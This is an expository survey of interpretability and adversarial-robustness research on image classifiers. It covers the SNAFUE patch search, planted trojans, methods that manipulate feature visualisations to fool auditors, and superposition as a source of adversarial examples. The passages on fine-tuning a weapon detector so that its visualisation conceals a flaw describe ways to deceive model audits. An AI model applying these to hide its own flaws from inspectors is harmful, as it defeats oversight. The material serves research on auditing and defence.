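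The short formula that best described one channel was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This channel contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", so Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue. The label changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks trained on the same data. Another channel supported "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had analysed.

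The method was also applied to a language network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units responded to the word "nobody" and made the output "contradiction" more likely. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly classify the sentence as contradicting one about three women preparing a meal.

The formulas are only rough descriptions. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, so the best formula and the channel shared only about a tenth of their combined area. In a sample of 128 channels, 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that the method explains only the highest activations. Their paper, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with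 Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extends it to several activation ranges.

Formulas can use only concepts that somebody has labelled in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced them with free text. For each unit they collect the 15 pictures that activate it most, mark the active regions as a set E, and look for the description d with the highest value of

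log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term is high if people would probably describe those regions with d. The second raises the score of descriptions that people rarely use, which favours specific ones. For example, if "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 overall, it scores −1.70. If "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0001, it scores −0.68 and is chosen, although it is slightly less probable for these regions.

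Two models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units estimate the probabilities. On four networks left out of training, the generated descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for text similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for single-concept labels. Some generated descriptions were plainly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments.

Hernandez and colleagues also used their descriptions to design copy/paste attacks, but they tailored each attack to a single picture. Describing a unit doesn't show what would turn one chosen class into another, so neither this method nor Mu and Andreas's can search for a specific error, such as classifying a bee as a fly.

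### Automating the search

In all these experiments a person had to think of the object to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell's follow-up automates this step with a method called SNAFUE. For a given source and target class, it

1. makes 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keeps the ten most effective;
2. runs these and 265,457 natural pictures through the network under test, a ResNet-18, and records their activations in the layer below the logits;
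3. selects the 300 natural pictures whose activations point most nearly in the same direction as those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten most likely classes;
4. pastes these into 50 pictures of the source class at random positions and keeps the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The third step is to search for natural pictures that the network represents similarly to the synthetic patch, regardless of how they look to people. The method found successful natural patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, three each from the atlases, the neuron descriptions and the feature-level attacks. The researchers then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most confuses it with, and ran the method on these pairs. They also ran it on 100 pairs of unrelated classes,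 with clothing as the source and traffic-related objects as the target.

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half of the pictures | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with at least one picture fooled | All but one | 87 |

Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children make it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the data. The network also confuses black-and-white birds with killer whales, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs, errors they attribute to its representations.

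For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of real pictures of the target class and screened them in the same way. 10.4% of these patches worked on at least half of the pictures, so showing part of the target object was somewhat more effective than the features SNAFUE found. The conditions were more favourable than those for the earlier baseline of 0.0024, because the two classes were similar, only the best patches were kept, and each patch covered about 15% of the picture instead of 6%.

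For unrelated classes, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the clothing pictures, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Either SNAFUE missed better natural patches, or the synthetic ones work largely through something that no natural picture in the collection shares. In the second case, a person who described what the synthetic patches show would have described the wrong cause.

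People also still have to interpret the results. For one pair, brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass all recurred in the patches, and it was unclear which mattered. When the researchers had an image-captioning network and ChatGPT summarise the patches, the summaries identified the cats and the children but called the black-and-white birds just "birds".

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), a successor to the original feature-level attack, retrains the generator so that it produces a range of adversarial patches instead of one per search. In the paper's test with deliberately planted flaws, the original attack did best on average among seven earlier methods.

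### Newer ways to name a flaw

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these diagnoses to vision transformers. *UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what activates a class in a network whose internals the user can't inspect. In a ResNet-50, water, waves and marine animals often activated "snorkel" even when the image contained no snorkel. The 2019 atlas of InceptionV1 also linked that class to the ocean and fish, which suggests that the association comes more from the training pictures than from either network's design. In vision transformers, typing scenes activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and straight edges of unrelated objects activated "horizontal bar".

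Naming the features inside a transformer requires extra care, because its layers mix information from across the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the part of a picture where a feature is most active is often not what activates it. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face. They confirmed this by inserting pieces of pictures: the pieces their method had identified as causes restored or suppressed a feature better than the pieces where it was most active.

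Once researchers have named a flaw and located it in the network, they can also test it by removing it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a transformer's "freight car" feature to several earlier features, including one for graffiti. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and compared pictures of graffiti alone with pictures of real freight cars. Across the classes they studied, removing one such feature, identified from a single picture, reduced the network's reliance on misleading cues almost as well as SpuFix, a method designed to do this.

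## How far synthesised patterns can be trusted

To find out what a feature does, researchers often describe the picture that activation maximisation produces for it. This practice, called *feature visualisation*, assumes that a pattern synthesised to excite a feature shows what the feature does on ordinary images. For example, it assumes that a channel whose synthetic picture is full of feathers also responds to feathers in photographs. But activation maximisation only searches for an input that produces a high activation, and does not constrain how the channel responds to any other input.

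### Building a misleading unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's synthetic picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To prove that this is possible, they built a *fooling circuit* into InceptionV1. It starts from two existing units in the last layer, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. A small added network, E, returns 1 for a natural image and 0 for a picture from a visualisation search. Three more units combine them:

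B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 7. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 7 and A is 7, the same as F. During a visualisation search, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0 and A is 3, the same as D. The search therefore produces an image of a donut, although in photographs A responds to feathers rather than donuts.

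The detector E can easily tell synthesised images from photographs, because the search starts from noise and its images never come to resemble photographs. It classified 99.49% of new inputs correctly. Geirhos and colleagues used one such circuit for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle the layer's visualisations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

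Their second method works without a detector. Synthetic pictures usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so the researchers added units with a bias so negative that only a visualisation search activates them. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same synthetic picture, and accuracy did not change. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

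Both methods require control over the network and leave extra parts in it that an inspector could find. They prove that a unit's synthetic picture can fail to match how the unit behaves on photographs, but not that this happens in networks nobody has tampered with.

### Testing an unmodified network

If a synthetic "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats in the layers before the last. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified InceptionV1, using ten classes with ten synthetic pictures each. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two pictures. They then rescaled the results so that photographs from different classes score 0 on average and photographs from the same class score 1. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph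 at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat at 0.35, the synthetic cat scores (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

The scores were close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as different from those for a real cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. An ordinary shift in the data doesn't explain this, since photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes still resembled others of their own kind much more closely in most layers.

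Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their data support a narrower claim. They compare whole layers, so a synthetic cat could contain the ears and eyes that matter but score poorly because it lacks the background and layout of a photograph. They also tested only one older network, one visualisation method and the units that represent classes. A high score would not prove much either. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the synthetic picture for a unit that detects only grass might show cows on grass, and that picture would score well.

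### What the maximum leaves open

A theorem in the same paper shows that a better search would not remove the problem. Suppose a perfect visualisation gives the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with the two activations themselves. Guessing the midpoint of those activations for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting the unit's activation can guarantee a smaller error.

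The proof needs only two functions of one variable, both equal to 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the same visualisation (the flat parts create ties, but a very slight slope would remove them). At x = 0.5, one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

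The table shows how much one would have to know about the unit beforehand.

| What is known about f | Can one predict f(x)? | Can one tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces, or never falls, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No, the error can still reach a quarter of the range | No |
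| It has a known Lipschitz constant | No | Only if the constant is small |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The row on Lipschitz constants connects this theorem to robustness. The two example functions have a steepest slope of 2. If the slope could not exceed 1, a function could only go from 0 to 1 in a straight line, and the visualisation would determine the whole function. But the computable upper bounds for large networks are far too high to help. When pixel values have limits, the visualisation may not determine even a linear function. For two pixels, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

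The theorem proves that a misleading function exists for every rule, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces one. An experiment they discuss, by Borowski and colleagues (2021), suggests that synthetic pictures of typical units are less misleading than in this worst case. Participants saw synthetic pictures that excite a unit the most and the least, then chose which of two photographs activates it strongly. They did better than chance, so the pictures contained some usable information. But the two photographs came from opposite extremes, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to an arbitrary photograph. People also did better when they saw strongly activating photographs instead of synthetic pictures.

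The theorem suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people did better with units whose search direction changed less in the first steps (rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path of the search, was unrelated to people's performance. Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Replacing the photographs

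The photographs that excite a channel most are an alternative to the synthetic picture and may be more informative, but the owner of a network can also change which photographs these are. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) found this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, where they fine-tuned AlexNet to change the top photographs of every channel in a layer while keeping its outputs the same. Their *push-down* attack lowers the activations for each channel's ten top photographs. Their *push-up* attack adds a penalty whenever any other training picture activates a channel more strongly than a set of 100 decoys, such as photographs of goldfish.

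After the push-up attack on the fifth convolutional layer, photographs of goldfish filled some or all of the top ten places in many channels. Accuracy went from about 56.5% to 56.3%. The synthetic pictures hardly changed. One still made its channel look like a cat detector, even though most of that channel's top photographs were now of goldfish.

In this case the synthetic picture was arguably the better guide. Channels' rankings of a large set of images after the attack had an average correlation of 0.65 with their rankings before it, so most of the channels' behaviour had survived. Which ten photographs rank highest is a tiny part of that behaviour, and an attacker can change it separately. But the attack didn't target the synthetic pictures, so their survival doesn't prove that they are hard to change.

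The same approach can hide a bias. Nanfack and colleagues took 200 units that respond to people and fine-tuned the network until the photographs that activated those units most were more evenly balanced between men and women. The differences in how the network classified men and women barely changed.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved the opposite result, also by fine-tuning alone. They changed a ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" output showed features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other classes almost perfectly. About 72 of the output's top 100 photographs were the same as before, so their mismatch with the visualisation revealed the change.

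In their second example, which resembles an audit, they trained a weapon detector on data that labelled every assault rifle "non-weapon". A visualisation of the detector's assault-rifle feature would have exposed the flaw, so they fine-tuned the network until the feature's synthetic picture looked like a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon. The manipulation was again detectable from photographs, because the 100 that activated the feature most strongly included no penguins.

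Comparing the two kinds of picture catches these attacks, but not all attacks. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both kinds at once with a method called ProxPulse. It raises a channel's activations throughout a small region around each of a few chosen photographs, so both the ranking of photographs and the search for a synthetic picture lead to those regions.

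| Manipulation | Network | Synthetic picture | Top photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | InceptionV1 | Replaced | Nearly unaffected, by design | 69.1% → 68.7% |
| Added silent units | ResNet-50 | Replaced | Unaffected, by design | No change |
| Gradient Slingshots | ResNet-50 | Replaced | Mostly kept | 76.1% → 75.1% |
| Push-up | AlexNet | Mostly kept | Replaced in many channels | 56.5% → 56.3% |
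| ProxPulse | AlexNet | Replaced | Replaced | 56.5% → 56.0% |

Bareeva and colleagues object that ProxPulse preserves the network's outputs but not its internal representations, so it may change what the channels do as well as how they look. The published figures support this for one layer, AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, where the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.28. The new pictures for that layer may therefore accurately show new behaviour. In the fifth layer the correlation was 0.75, so that layer is better evidence of deception.

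ProxPulse also left traces in a channel's *circuit*, the set of earlier channels and weights on which the channel mainly depends. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only the most important 30% of the weights behind one manipulated channel, its original synthetic picture came back. They then designed another attack that changed the circuits as well, though it worked less well on several circuits at once.

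### Flaws with known triggers

To measure how often synthetic pictures lead people to the right explanation, researchers need a feature whose explanation they already know. In their 2023 red-teaming study, Casper and colleagues planted 12 *trojans*, four each of three types, in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a particular *trigger*. They did this by fine-tuning the network on altered training data, which lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

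- A *patch* trigger is a small picture pasted into an image, such as a smiley emoji that produces the label "bullfrog". The researchers altered one training image in 3,000 and blurred the patch's edges, so that the network wouldn't simply learn to detect sharp edges.
- A *style* trigger is a texture applied to the whole image by style transfer. For example, a piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler".
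- A *natural feature* trigger is an object that is already in the photograph. The researchers used a detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, for instance, and relabelled some of them "cicada".

The patch triggers produced the intended label in 92% to 98% of test images and the style triggers in 82% to 100%, but the natural features did so in only 31% to 43%. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class. To train this restriction into the network, the researchers also added those triggers to images of other classes and kept their correct labels.

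The researchers adapted seven existing methods and added two of their own. Each method searched for patterns that produce the target label, and the researchers kept the best ten of 100 pictures.

| Method | How it makes its pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Looks for a small pattern that triggers the target label | No clear success |
| Target output, Fourier | Excites the target class's output, building the picture from waves | No clear success |
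| Hidden units, Fourier | Does the same for ten hidden units that support the target class | No clear success |
| Target output, CPPN | Excites the target's output, with a small network drawing the picture | Among the best |
| Hidden units, CPPN | Does the same for ten hidden units | Worse than the target output |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises the patch's pixels directly | In between |
| Feature-level adversary | Changes an image generator's activations | Among the best |
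| Retrained generator (new) | Trains the generator to produce many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Finds natural pictures with features like those of a synthetic patch | Among the best |

A thousand people then tried to identify the triggers. Nine groups of 100 each saw the pictures from one method, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People who saw the best single method's pictures chose correctly 49% of the time on average. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, they recognised it in about 42% of cases. The group that saw all nine methods' pictures scored highest, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

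No method reliably helped people identify the style triggers. Pictures of hidden units also did poorly, which matters because researchers mostly use feature visualisation to interpret hidden units. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and that pictures of single units include distracting features unrelated to the trojan.

These scores are modest, but in a test of 16 *attribution* methods, many struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Attribution methods mark the parts of a given image that influenced the answer, and in this test they had images that contained the trigger, which the synthesis methods did not.

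### A competition with secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the same 12 trojans and four more with secret triggers. A team led by Yun set a new record on the original 12 by retraining a generator with a method that also uses differences between the trojaned network and a clean one. Style triggers remained hard to find.

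For the secret triggers, entrants had to name the object themselves instead of choosing from a list.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

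Only two entries found all four trojans, and both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, translates words into directions in the network's feature space instead of synthesising pictures, and measures how much each direction affects the target class. To identify the trojan, it looks for words that matter more to the trojaned network than to the clean one.

Prototype Generation optimises pixels to activate the target class. Its designers found that maximising the class's output tended to produce the ordinary features of the class and hide the trigger. They changed the objective to reduce this tendency, but it remained visible. The pattern that most strongly activates a class may therefore omit the feature an investigator is looking for.

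### From planted flaws to real ones

Trojans are planted deliberately, and they may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer. The methods were also given the target class, and sometimes the source class, whereas an investigator looking for an unknown flaw has neither. If the flaw comes from ordinary training data, the investigator also has no clean copy of the network for comparison, since a copy trained on the same data would probably have the flaw too.

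Finding trojans is thus weak evidence that a method will find real flaws. Failing to find them is more informative, but the method could still be good at finding kinds of flaw that the 12 trojans don't include. The natural feature trojans are probably the closest to real flaws, because they are weaker and come from objects that were already in the photographs. Any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way as the trojaned network learned to associate them with cicadas.

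The scoring can also count a correct discovery as a mistake. In the competition, the SNAFUE entry gave "boxing gloves" as the trigger for a trojan whose target was "punching bag", and "barrel" for one whose target was "drum". Neither was the planted trigger, but a network could easily confuse or associate these objects with the targets, so the method may have found real weaknesses that nobody had planted. This could be tested by pasting boxing gloves into other photographs and checking whether the trojaned network and a clean one classify them as "punching bag".

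### Proving an error and explaining a feature

A synthetic pattern can prove that an error exists without explaining the feature behind it. If pasting a patch into a photograph of a bee makes the network classify the image as a fly, anyone can reproduce that error, whether or not the patch activates the same units as a real photograph or a person can say what it depicts. Even in the network with the fooling circuit, the synthetic donut does excite the "feather" unit, but it would be wrong to infer that a photograph of a donut does too.

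An explanation of an error should also hold for other images, so it needs to be tested on them, for example with the copy/paste tests in the previous section. Natural patches rarely work for some categories, such as clothing and traffic-related objects. In these cases, the synthetic patches still prove that the errors exist, but any explanation based on how the patches look remains unconfirmed.

A harmless-looking picture cannot rule out a flaw in a network either, as the penguin in the weapon detector shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and advise against relying on it to audit a network that somebody else trained.

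## How feature-space weakness gives rise to adversarial examples

The later layers of a classifier receive only features, so every adversarial example must work by changing them. This is true of any network, so it can't be used to predict which input changes will fool a particular one. The hypothesis to test is that the way a network arranges its features determines which small input changes will fool it and whether the same changes will fool other networks. Stevinson and colleagues test this hypothesis most directly. Other researchers trace adversarial examples to the near-linear response of networks, to the training data or to impurities in the learned weights.

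### Linearity, brittle cues and dense mixtures

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny changes to an input add up in a unit's weighted sum. This explains the size of the effect and why attacks that follow the gradient succeed. But it holds for almost any weights, so it can't explain why a network is sensitive to one pattern and not to another.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the class even though people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using these features.

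*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) restates their main experiment. It is the same relabelling test as for universal patterns, but with a separate perturbation for each picture. A picture of a dog is altered until some network classifies it as a cat, then added to a new network's training set with the label "cat". If the target classes are random, only the perturbation helps to predict the label, yet the new network learns to classify ordinary pictures. In a harder version, the visible dog also helps to predict the wrong label, and the new network still learns the non-robust features.

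This doesn't prove that every adversarial example works that way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without using non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that only some non-robust features cause the wrong answers, and a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only in supervised training. It also collects unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a network without an attacker.

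According to the theory of *feature purification*, adversarial examples arise from the weights a network learns. Researchers at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University developed the theory, and Microsoft Research published a summary in 2020. The theory assumes *sparse coding*, in which each picture is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Ideally, each unit would respond to one pattern. The researchers proved that in ordinary training each unit also acquires a *dense mixture*, which consists of tiny weights on many other patterns.

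Suppose the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and a unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. A picture made of ten of the others at full strength raises the unit's sum by only 0.1. An attacker who adds all 10,000 others, each at a strength of 0.01, raises the sum by 1, as much as the unit's own pattern would at full strength. This change is less than a third as long as the picture.

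According to the theory, adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps the main patterns. Synthetic pictures of a network's units looked cleaner after adversarial training, though there are reasons not to rely on such pictures (see the previous section). The perturbations that fooled the network also looked less like noise. The researchers call their results provisional because natural images have structure beyond sparsity, and the researchers still want to extend the theorem to deeper networks.

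### Interference between features

In research on superposition, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as having wheels, that a layer represents as a direction in its feature space. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are approximately

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read feature j, later layers take the dot product of h with vⱼ. For directions of length 1, the result is

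vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum over all other i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is called *interference*. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. A layer that represents more than m features is in superposition, and some of its directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that natural data never produces.

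*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes in practice because there were other convincing theories.

### Deriving the most damaging change

Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could compute the true class even after a perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. Their network has a linear head and a linear tail:

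h = W_e x

z = W_d h

The logit of class c is z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the row of W_d that gives the direction for class c. Because the layer h has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class directions cannot all be orthogonal. The networks still reach more than 95% accuracy.

Suppose the network answers j and the attacker wants k. The lead of k over j is

z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · h

An input change δ moves the features by W_e δ, so it raises this lead by

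(w_k − w_j)ᵀ W_e δ = δ · [W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)]

Among all changes of a given L2 length, the one that points the same way as the vector in brackets gives the largest dot product. The optimal change is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

The difference between the tail's scores for classes k and j is most sensitive to feature changes along w_k − w_j, and W_eᵀ maps this direction to an input change. Because the formula gives an input change directly, reachability is not an obstacle here.

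Each entry of δ is the dot product of one input's column in W_e with w_k − w_j. In the trained networks, the columns for a class's inputs pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's readout row. The best attack would change only the evidence for j and k if all the class directions were at right angles to each other, but it also changes the evidence for other classes when the directions overlap.

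In an example with four classes and two dimensions, each class writes to and reads from a single direction. The attacker wants to change the answer from class 1 to class 2, so the relevant difference is w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the table shows them multiplied by 0.16.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
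| Evidence before | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score before | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Change δ | −0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Evidence after | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Score after | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. The directions of classes 1 and 3 are opposite, so adding evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1. Similarly, removing evidence for class 4 raises the score of class 2.

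With four dimensions and four directions at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and the network would still choose class 1 (0.84 against 0.56). The attacker could make it choose class 2 only by giving class 2 the most evidence, which would make class 2 the correct answer.

### Tests in the artificial task

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's perturbations with those from an L2 PGD attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, versus zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output hardly changed the similarity in the two larger cases.

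This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the lead of k over j. An attack that follows gradients should therefore come close to it whether or not the directions overlap. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients also agreed with the formula, but less well. For the Square Attack, which searches at random, the similarity was 0.55 in the largest network.

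Some experiments removed the overlap between class directions. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each tested size produced no adversarial examples. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

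Vulnerability also grew with compression. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Adding classes probably makes the task harder even without compression, because the top two classes tend to have closer scores. But that can't explain most of the drop, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy under attack.

The arrangement of the classes matters as well as the amount of compression. If classes 1 and 2 are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 is halfway between them at (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (1, −1)/√2 instead, the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2, although the layer still has two dimensions and three classes.

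### Why attacks transfer

If the arrangement determines the attack, a perturbation should fool a second network when both networks have arranged their features alike. The directions themselves needn't match. Suppose the second network's feature space is a rotated copy of the first, so that a rotation Q turns W_e into QW_e and every w_c into Qw_c. Then the optimal change is

(QW_e)ᵀ (Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀ QᵀQ (w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

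because QᵀQ is the identity. Only the angles between directions matter.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which features occur together in the data. Interference is most harmful between features that are often active together, so training tends to keep those features apart. Strong correlations leave few ways to do this, so networks with different random starting weights end up with nearly the same arrangement. Similarity in the table is the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines between class directions.

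| Evidence in the data | Similarity, six classes in two dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a circle, and neighbours occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

The data changed along with the arrangement, so this experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. A stricter test would keep the data fixed and compare pairs of networks that happen to have similar or different arrangements. But the 5% figure is still informative, because the networks in that row learned the same task from the same kind of data and yet had mostly different weaknesses.

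### Attacks on image classifiers

For image classifiers, the researchers inserted a narrow layer before the logits of a vision transformer. The rows of the final weight matrix give the class directions there. For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they compared two lists with one number per class:

- how strongly the pixel change pushes up that class's logit, estimated from the gradient;
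- how much that class's direction overlaps with the direction of the attack, w_c · (w_t − w_s).

They left out s and t, which would match in any successful attack. When an attack made the network label a truck as a car, for example, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the average correlation between the two lists, and the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks with and without an attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

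| Width of the layer ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The low accuracy of the narrowest networks doesn't explain the pattern, because on ResNet-50 the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%. The pattern also appears without an inserted layer. Stronger *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, made a transformer's 384 activations vary mostly along six directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

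Part of the 0.89 correlation comes from having only two dimensions. Each logit changes by approximately w_c · Δh, where Δh is the change in the features. If the class directions were spread evenly around the plane, a random Δh that favoured the target over the source would still give an average correlation of roughly 0.6. Comparing real attacks with such random changes would show how much the geometry contributes to the correlation.

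The accuracy under attack is a bigger problem for the explanation. In the artificial task, attacks stopped working once the layer was wide enough for all the classes. Here, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten made little difference. The attack turned about 80% of the correct answers into wrong ones in the narrowest networks and about 85% in the widest.

Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures rose with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Their conclusion seems right, but overlap among the final class directions can't be the main cause of the vulnerability in the widest networks. The overlap predicts which other classes an attack will disturb much better than it predicts whether the attack will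 succeed.

Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the inserted layer doesn't prevent it. Testing this requires finding those layers' features, which are unlabeled. The paper has only preliminary results for these layers, from sparse autoencoders. It claims that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and suggests that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

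### Adversarial examples without superposition

Adversarial examples can arise without superposition. Vilucchio and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and derived the probability that an attack exists which leaves the true score unchanged.

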